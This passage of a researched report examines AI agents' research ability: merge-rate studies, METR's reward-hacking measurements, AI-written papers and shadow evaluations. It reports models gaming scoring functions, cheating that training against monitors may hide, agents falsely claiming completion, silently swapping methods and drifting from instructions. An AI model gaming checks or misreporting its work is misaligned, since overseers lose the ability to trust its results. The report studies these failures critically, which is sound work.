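A third possible explanation is that work can earn a passing score without being good enough to use, and METR has checked for this. It began with ordinary software because the maintainers of open-source projects already decide every day whether to merge proposed changes into the main code. Another reason was its finding in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faulty problems.

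The first comparison used 18 real issues from two large projects, which had taken maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task needed.

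These numbers are small, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. The two projects also have unusually strict standards. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The changes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

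Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, merge rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

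Some rejections concerned style, but in others the change broke other code or failed to fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. Still, someone who took a 60% score to mean "resolves 60% of real issues" would have been far too optimistic about these models.

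Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that the tests in open-source projects often check one specific change, and so can reject other valid solutions. When METR had maintainers review a small set of changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues. In that sample, the tests were much more likely to pass bad work than to fail good work, but other benchmarks may differ.

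The maintainers' study also provides a weak test of the selection argument. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, as the argument predicts. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a larger standard error. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than automatic scores. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests did not measure. That gain fits the reply better than the selection argument, unless Anthropic had found its own way to train for quality.

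### Cheating on the score

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task. METR uses "reward hacking" to mean any way of cheating on a task, such as tampering with the scoring program or finding a stored answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30%, and on one RE-Bench task the model cheated in every run.

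The agent probably bypassed the scoring function more often on RE-Bench because it could read the whole function. That access makes RE-Bench suitable for trial and error, but it also made the function easier to bypass and may have given the agent the idea. METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and used different scaffolding, so access to the scoring function may not explain the whole difference.

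The model seemed to understand the tasks. After one case of cheating, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, the model still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thinks it could probably tell that the scenario was artificial. The human experts also had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

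METR excludes the cheating it finds from its published scores, so these rates do not mean that 30% of the reported RE-Bench successes were false. But a score is still only as reliable as the search for cheating behind it. To test that search, METR applied two methods to RE-Bench runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It inspected unusually high scores by hand, and it had a language model flag suspicious runs. Both methods found two cases, the language model alone found two more, and the manual inspection alone found one more.

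By June 2026, cheating could greatly change a model's result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
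|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed attempts can change the result a lot.

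METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, and the time horizon contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

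Cheating may be harder to notice in research than on a benchmark. METR found many of its cases because a score was impossibly good, but in the near-copies study, a false gain of half a point would look just like a real one. METR also argues that research on preventing misalignment has fewer robust measures than work on training speed or prediction error, so reward hacking could hinder its automation more than that of other AI research. Using a language model as the judge would not remove the problem, because an agent could learn to convince the judge instead of doing good work.

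If misleading scores were the main explanation, careful human grading and scoring programs that are harder to cheat would remove most of the apparent gap between benchmark scores and research performance. Scores would fall, especially for the models that cheat most, and the agents that still scored well would also do well on open research questions. If agents passed strict human review on engineering tasks and still did poor research, misleading scores could not fully explain the gap.

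A drop in detected cheating would be harder to interpret. Training might have taught models to stop cheating, or only to cheat in ways that monitors miss. METR cites experiments in which training against a monitor had the second effect. It was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. METR argues that telling the two possibilities apart would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside evaluators usually do not get before a model's release.

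## How good are the papers that AI systems write on their own?

Since 2024, several groups have built agents that write whole machine-learning papers, and a few of those papers have passed peer review. In peer review, a few researchers from the same field read each paper submitted to a conference or journal and recommend accepting or rejecting it. No program can reliably score research papers in their place.

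A paper written by an AI system can be bad because the work behind it is wrong, for instance because the code doesn't do what the text describes. Better debugging would help with faulty code. A paper can also be correct but too banal for anyone to need its answer, and debugging would not help with that.

### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The best-known paper-writing system is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI developed with university researchers. The version in *The AI Scientist* (2024) needed a person to write starting code for each topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process.

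A person gives the system a research area. A language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis, a reason it is interesting and a plan of experiments. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, and drops any idea too close to published work.

The experiments form a tree. The model writes a simple program to test the idea, runs it and plots the results, and a second model that can read images checks the plots. If the program crashes or a plot is misleading, the system marks that attempt as buggy and may try to repair it later. Successful attempts become starting points for variations. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next.

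This is a sensible way to find working code, but the attempt that looks best may only have been lucky, as with trying sixteen filters on near-duplicate web pages. The system partly guards against this by repeating selected experiments with different random starting values and reporting the average and the spread.

The model writes the paper by filling in a conference template section by section from its notes, and searches the literature again for citations. An "Automated Reviewer", also a language model, then writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a verdict. The process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

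### The workshop trial

In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the leading machine-learning conferences. The organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance.

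According to Yamada and colleagues, the organisers thought they would very likely have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the organisers skipped the final meta-review because of the withdrawal, and could in theory still have rejected it.

People chose the papers but changed nothing in them. The team filtered the system's output at each stage and kept papers that suited the workshop, were formatted correctly, and had code that ran and properly implemented the idea. As Yamada and colleagues point out, without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find the three good ones. Checking that code does what a paper claims is also one of the harder parts of reviewing research, and here people did it before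 the reviewers saw the papers.

The successful paper tested a way of training neural networks to combine familiar parts into new wholes. The method penalised large changes in the network's internal representation from one step of a sequence to the next. On made-up arithmetic problems, it did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. This negative result suited the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which looks for ideas that failed. But a faulty implementation can also produce a negative result. In their 2025 report, Yamada and colleagues note a possible overlap between datasets, inaccurate figure captions, and an unclear account of which part of the network the penalty applied to. Overlap would be a serious flaw in a study of how well networks handle unfamiliar problems.

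The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team reviewed all three papers itself and concluded that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. *Nature* published the team's research on the system in March 2026, according to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026). People wrote that article, so its acceptance is evidence that the system is of scientific interest, but not evidence about the quality of the papers the system writes.

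### Zochi's conference paper

Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a harder test when the main conference of ACL 2025, a leading meeting on language technology, accepted a paper it had largely produced. The paper describes an automated method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Intology says people made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors. If that was all they did, Zochi did the research itself, but Intology has a commercial interest in this account.

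Developers also use the label "AI-generated" for papers to which people contributed in quite different ways. Sakana AI mentions another group that submitted papers to an ICLR track for very short papers. People had written the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations. On average, the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers.

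### Bugs

In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) assessed 28 publicly available papers written by five AI systems. DeepReviewer-14B, a language model trained to review papers, rated each one from 1 to 10, where 6 means acceptable.

| System | Papers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Zochi | 2 | 4.63 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.75 |
| AI Scientist, first version | 10 | 3.35 |
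| AI Researcher | 7 | 2.57 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.33 |

The review model found weak experiments in all 28 papers and unclear or flawed methods in 27. A reviewer asked for weaknesses will usually find some, so these counts would mean more if Zhu and colleagues had also given the model a set of human-written papers. Members of the same group had built both DeepReviewer and CycleResearcher. The lowest average, for the three AI Scientist-v2 papers, is especially hard to interpret. Those papers are probably the ones from the workshop trial, where human reviewers gave one of them an average of 6.33, so either the model was too harsh or the workshop was lenient.

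In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) of the research lab Lossfunk describe how they built a chain of six agents and tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea.

One of the failed attempts was supposed to combine two published methods for planning with a learned model of the world. Training was slow, and the agent hit its limits after 1% of the planned steps. It then rewrote the program around a simpler standard method, which it described as more efficient. The new program could run, but it no longer tested the idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and saw it repeatedly when tasks were long or complicated. Agents also went back to outdated software libraries despite explicit instructions, and lost track of settings they had chosen earlier. One agent reported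 that it had validated its hypothesis, but its perfect score came from a placeholder reward.

The fourth attempt led to a paper on detecting prompts that trick chatbots into breaking their rules. It reported that a plausible detection method fails. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer scored it, and it also passed a code audit. But people picked the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers inspired them, stopped most of the failing experiments, and toned down overoptimistic claims in the final text.

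Good writing can hide these problems. *ScientistOne* (2026) compares several paper-writing systems using an automated reviewer. Every system scored highest on clarity, averaging between 2.5 and 3.1, and lowest on soundness, averaging between 1.1 and 2.3. One of the generated papers claimed a delay of under a millisecond, but its own table listed 7.9 milliseconds.

### False claims of completion

Placeholder rewards and missing experiments would do less harm if agents reported them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite *FrontierChallenge* (2026), by the Apodex Team, which found that three quarters of failed agent runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Ten models from different developers each attempted 97 scientific workflows, in fields such as chemistry, materials and life science, using Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for coding agents. Of the 970 runs, 849 failed, and 641 of those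 (75.5%) ended with a message that contained completion wording.

Of the 121 passing runs, 90.1% (about 109) also used such wording. In total, about 750 runs ended with a message that sounded finished, and 14.5% of those had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs, so the last message was almost useless for telling success from failure.

The figure doesn't mean that agents lied about 641 runs, because a run had to satisfy essentially every requirement to pass, and in many failed runs the agent had done most of the work. A search for completion wording also catches messages in which the agent goes on to admit a gap. The workflows also had fixed questions and data, and differ a lot from writing a machine-learning paper.

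Studies that define misreporting more strictly still find it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, agents reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of failed steps, usually with plenty of time left. They did the same in 73% of successful steps. One agent running on Claude Fable 5.1 was converting a program to a newer version of Python when its own checker flagged 11 functions, and the agent judged them acceptable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs had misleading reports, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

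*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines work closer to writing papers. Eight models each attempted 100 research tasks, for 800 runs in total. The study found that agents overclaimed in 78.1% of runs, described a method that didn't match their code in 72.1%, and used circular validation, in which a test assumes what it is supposed to show, in 69.0%. The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that agents noticed a problem and didn't correct it. If agents already notice many of their own errors, a scaffold that forces them to act on those errors might help a good deal. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.8 to the small GPT-5 mini, so the best of them probably failed less often than these averages suggest.

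### Banality

An agent could fix every bug and still write papers that nobody needs. The best evidence on this comes from two studies in which people rated research ideas and then carried them out.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine of them wrote research ideas, and 79 rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The reviewers considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

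In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas from the model and from humans. Each expert was randomly assigned an idea, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their advantage in novelty, and according to Gusev and Bernal Neira's summary, reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher.

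A written proposal can seem original because nobody has asked why others haven't tried it. Sometimes the reason is that the idea doesn't work or that a simpler method does the same job, which often becomes clear only when someone runs the experiment.

Human experts carried out both sets of ideas in the follow-up, so faulty code by agents cannot explain why the model's ideas lost their lead. This weakens the main argument of Zhu and colleagues, who hold that AI systems already have good ideas and mostly lack the ability to implement them. They cite the first study's novelty ratings, but the follow-up suggests that those ratings overstated how good the ideas were. However, the follow-up included only 43 projects, the model dates from 2024, and results may differ in other fields.

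One explanation for weak ideas is that papers rarely discuss why an obvious approach fails, so a model trained on them has little chance to learn this. Experienced researchers often know it from their own failed projects or from colleagues. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in existing methods when they used it on open problems.

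Automated novelty checks only partly compensate. In tests that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, the checks often gave the right verdict for weak reasons, and missed earlier work that was spread across several papers or absent from the index they searched. They also cannot show whether a new result matters, since an idea may be missing from the literature because nobody thought it was worth the compute to test.

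### Why acceptance is weak evidence

Developers tend to announce acceptances and often don't report failed submissions. If a developer submits twenty papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 88%. Sakana AI did report its two rejections, which makes its result easier to interpret. At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, about two of three ordinary papers would be accepted on average. The AI Scientist had one accepted, after people had selected its best work.

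Peer review is also partly random. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the papers. Yamada and colleagues report that in 2021, a committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other had accepted, but accepted only 17% of those that the other had rejected. A single acceptance or rejection is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a paper near the borderline, and the AI Scientist's two unsuccessful papers may have been unlucky.

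Reviewers also miss many errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that experimenters had put into a manuscript. In another trial, 68% of 203 reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Machine-learning reviewers may do better, but they too mostly judge the text, which may not show that the agent replaced the method with a simpler one.

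These limits matter more for papers written by agents than for those written by people. A reviewer usually assumes that the author ran the experiments as described and checked the results. Human authors risk their reputations if that assumption is false. An agent can quickly produce one well-written paper after another without anyone having checked them.

### The developers' reply

Developers of these systems mostly accept the criticisms but argue that the criticisms will soon be out of date. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and invented citations, but expect progress to continue, because new machine-learning methods often start out badly flawed and improve within a few years. When they ran the AI Scientist with a range of models, newer models produced better papers, and using more compute per paper also improved the results.

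The evidence for this trend comes from the Automated Reviewer, which Yamada and colleagues consider about as accurate as human reviewers. Both have a balanced accuracy of 66%, which is the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers that should get in and how often it rejects papers that shouldn't. But they tend to make opposite errors. The Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the 2025 ICLR papers that the conference had accepted and rejected only 48% of those the conference had rejected. For the human committees at NeurIPS, the two rates were 48% and 83%.

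A reviewer that accepts about half of all rejected papers is a poor guide to whether a paper is good enough. It may still rank models in the right order, so the upward trend could be real even if it accepts too many papers. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated review process accepted 10 of 37 papers by autonomous systems, but human experts who reviewed those ten were markedly more critical.

The developers are right that much of the evidence is old. The idea studies used a model from 2024, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later replication of them. The 28 papers came from systems from 2024 and early 2025. Lossfunk used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models have replaced all three. False claims of completion are a more current problem, since *FrontierChallenge* included models from summer 2026 and *Multi-step SWE* included Claude Fable 5.1.

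Google's ScientistTwo, which Gusev and Bernal Neira discuss, produced the strongest recent result in the developers' favour. It worked on problems from 107 conference papers and, according to its developers, improved on the published method in 86 of them. The average cost was about $3,800 per problem in the 33 cases with cost figures. Nine people reviewed a sample of 33 of its papers and rated them about as highly as human-written papers that conferences had accepted. One AI reviewer accepted 92% of the papers, but the system had used that reviewer while writing them. A second AI reviewer, which was not used in development, accepted 72%.

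If independent researchers confirm these results, agents can write ordinary conference papers under favourable conditions. Each problem came from a published paper and included a dataset and a scoring program, so people had already decided what was worth studying and how to measure success.

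## What happens when agents take on researchers' open questions?

An AI company that wanted agents to do its research would probably start by giving them questions its own researchers were working on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents in roughly this way, using a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a finished paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper on the same question. The original paper's authors then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

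The agent has no scoring program to work towards, and it can't look up the answer or have learned it in training, because the paper isn't online. The graders have spent months on the question, whereas an ordinary peer reviewer may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the topic.

### Two questions and six days

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute posed the first question, which was about the personas of language models, or stable patterns of behaviour such as being formal or cautious. Fine-tuning a model toward a trait changes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers asked whether those changes could serve as coordinates in a "trait space", so that someone could measure a model's persona and adjust it one trait at a time.

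The second came from a group at the University of Toronto and concerned TabPFN, a model that reads table rows with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows without further training. If the new rows come from different conditions, such as another hospital's patients, its predictions can get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped but stays silent when the data has changed harmlessly. It also had to show that the alarm depended on something specific to this kind of model.

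Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, a Linux machine, web access, and five days, which Kirgis and colleagues later extended to six. The original authors had helped set budgets they thought were enough for the question. The agents could check their remaining time and money and delegate work to subagents. They could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

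Before the results were known, the median prediction among twelve of the study's co-authors was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

### The grades

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
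| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". The agent had hand-picked five traits and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. A model fine-tuned on text full of cheerful words will use more cheerful words, so this measure could make the method look more successful than it was. The method had no advantage when the agent compared it fairly with an existing way of steering models.

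Viet Nguyen objected mainly to the TabPFN paper's logic. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The paper also proposed a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen thought it closely resembled two published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones.

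The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't get past was a bug in OpenClaw, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed. Nine of the eleven co-authors who answered a question about this had expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

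A few of the findings also interested the reviewers. Earlier research had shown that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material can make it misbehave much more broadly. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of such material did not have this effect, and Africa knew of no published paper with that result. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. So the agents started from reasonable ideas, and most of what went wrong happened later.

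### The TabPFN run, hour by hour

The TabPFN agent started with 120 hours. Its instructions were not to write the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. It began with its most ambitious idea. Within fourteen hours it had tested six approaches on real tables whose data it had altered, and had rejected all six.

Some exploration continued into the second day, but the agent committed to its main finding, a negative one, 40 hours earlier than it had planned. It rejected the last of its six approaches with more than 100 hours left and never tried another.

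It spent most of the remaining time making the negative result more thorough. Four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found and fixed the fault. It sent a first draft to its AI reviewers and then went through ten rounds of review and revision, each of which ended in a "Weak Reject". At one point, repeating the experiments on a second tabular model seemed to overturn the finding. The agent checked the statistics and found that this was an error. (A careless researcher might have published the more exciting result.)

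The agent declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues gave it another day, and it submitted a final version two hours before the new deadline. Its own last review was still a "Weak Reject", and it had about $1,770 (59%) of its $3,000 budget left.

The personas agent stopped exploring even sooner. It had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods, but it saw some good early results from the first and stopped after five hours without testing the others. With its extra day, it spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method. When that failed, it stopped, having used just over a third of its money.

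### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about how much evidence a conclusion needs. Both agents used data that was artificial, hand-picked or too narrow, and dropped promising ideas after small tests.

A small test often misses a real effect. Suppose that, in the study of near-copied web pages, removing the copies really adds half a point, and that runs with identical settings vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the team compares one run of each version, it has about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An agent that tested six ideas this way would drop all six about 40% of the time, even if all of them worked.

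Small tests don't fully explain the TabPFN run. Nguyen wrote that these signals don't work in his experience either, so the agent may have been right to reject them. But it had no good reason to claim that nothing else would work, or to stop looking.

The agents also responded poorly to criticism, much of which was accurate. Africa complained that the traits looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review had called them "the friendliest possible case". The TabPFN agent's reviewer had pointed out that six failed statistics did not establish that no advantage existed, and Nguyen made the same objection. But the reviews mixed serious faults with many small ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They dealt with the small ones, added caveats and narrowed their claims. Africa observed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded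 each one."

The AI reviews also disagreed. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the agents' own reviewers and the other tools were much more critical. Both agents gave the favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

These two runs don't show whether AI reviewers are good enough to help train research agents, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

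A third failure was that neither agent backtracked far enough. Both reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its project and started again, although either could have given the original question to a fresh subagent that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Some co-authors think this happened because the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

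The fourth failure was poor use of time and money. The agents stopped with money unspent while their own reviewers were still rejecting the work. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learn from text written by people, who work much more slowly. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, so the last 3.5 hours of the TabPFN run were more useful to the agent than they would have been to a person.

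Finally, the agents followed their instructions less and less as the days went on. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Each could get one paid review from the best outside tool, but only one did. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. This is a better record than most of the paper-writing systems have, and the checking may be part of the reason.

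### The same question with another model

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold for coding agents, to find out whether the model or the scaffold had caused the earlier problems. This time the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early and gave it a new review of its paper.

The agent managed its budget badly in a different way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left on the clock. Most of that went on trying out hypotheses. By the time the agent began testing its preferred solution on a larger scale, it had used most of its money, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The paper had underpowered experiments, badly formatted figures and no new contribution, according to Kirgis and colleagues. (The published scores cover only the two Opus papers.)

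The agent's one clear advantage was that it found and used a dataset with a real change in conditions. It also wrote down its hypotheses before testing them and reported a negative result honestly.

Two models from different companies, in different scaffolds, failed in similar ways on the same question, so a simple software fault is an unlikely explanation. A scaffold designed for long research projects might still do better, for example by requiring a minimum sample size before the agent may drop an idea, or by setting aside a third of the budget for a second attempt. In the survey before the runs, eleven of the twelve co-authors answered "yes" or "maybe" when asked whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure.

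Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their scaffold by having Claude Fable 5 revise it using the logs of two pilot runs, but the model made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research. Having the agents reason more helped more than revising the scaffold. In the pilots, Opus 4.8 had run without extended reasoning, and its papers were too poor to send to the reviewers.

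### What two papers can show

Two questions are a small sample, and both came from the same kind of research. Agents might do better on more incremental questions, which make up a large part of AI development. The study also has no human baseline, because nobody gave a researcher new to the topic the same six days. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time. The grades show that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but not whether a person would have done better in six days.

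The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and had co-authored the study. Any of these could have made them harsher. Their specific objections are easier to trust than their exact scores because other people can check the objections. For example, a reader can confirm that a paper has no figures, or that six failed signals don't prove that no signal could work.

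The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed. A researcher with nothing to show after a week can say so, while an agent that has to hand in a paper may be more likely to present failed experiments as a negative result. This could partly explain the TabPFN paper, but it doesn't explain why the agent stopped looking for another approach with more than 100 hours left.

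OpenClaw may also have held the agents back. A bug in how it handled Anthropic's models forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. If the restarts had mattered a lot, the TabPFN agent should have done much worse than the personas agent, but their papers had similar faults. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on the scaffold as much as on the model.

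Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They recruited co-authors with other views and published the reviews and most of the other evidence, but kept one set of logs private because the original paper wasn't yet public. Their group had earlier reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that an agent running the older Opus 4.6 in a similar OpenClaw setup had, on its own, built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. That job has many steps, but it is clear at the end whether the app is in the store.

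### Withholding the published method

Shadow evaluations need expert graders, which makes them slow and hard to repeat. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses a scoring program instead to test whether agents can come up with a new method. It takes five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removes each paper's own method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison. An agent then has to invent a replacement that beats the older methods, and the paper's original result provides a human reference.

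The agent ran on GPT-5, with one GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use. In 15 runs, three on each paper, it beat the best older method once, on a technique for explaining time-series predictions. That result was better than the published method on one of the task's two measures (0.589 against 0.463) but worse on the other (0.525 against 0.602). Across all runs, the agent completed 26.5% of the smaller tasks the papers were divided into.

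To find the cause, Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. They also told the agent the main idea of the missing method. This made almost no difference on the continual-learning paper, which is about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. On a reinforcement-learning paper, the agent understood the idea, but its program never produced the artificial training data that the method depends on. It scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method. The hint helped more on a materials science paper, though the result was still below those of the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that the agent's main weakness was execution rather than ideas.

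This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where the agents were good at execution. The most likely reason is that the tests used different models and budgets. GPT-5 came out almost a year before Opus 4.8's shadow evaluation and had a budget of $10, compared with $3,000 for the later agents. As agents got better at engineering, weaknesses in their judgement probably became easier to see, because an agent has to get an experiment working before anyone can tell whether it was worth running.

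Both studies found that the agents explored little. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on the continual-learning paper, and all of them used the same basic method. The agents chose different names, such as CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but every version added small trainable parts to the model and penalised changes to its important weights. This happened even though the task allowed any approach and the instructions encouraged the agents to search the literature. Running such an agent twenty times would cost twenty times as much as running it once and still test more or less one idea.

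Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex did not close the gap. Codex, the better of the two at debugging, averaged 62% of the published methods' scores, but the older methods already scored above 90% on most of the papers.

### Newer models on scientists' follow-up questions

The models in these studies are no longer the best available. In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues published results for nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in *Into the Unknown*. They asked ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-up studies they would like to see. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, with only a few in machine learning.

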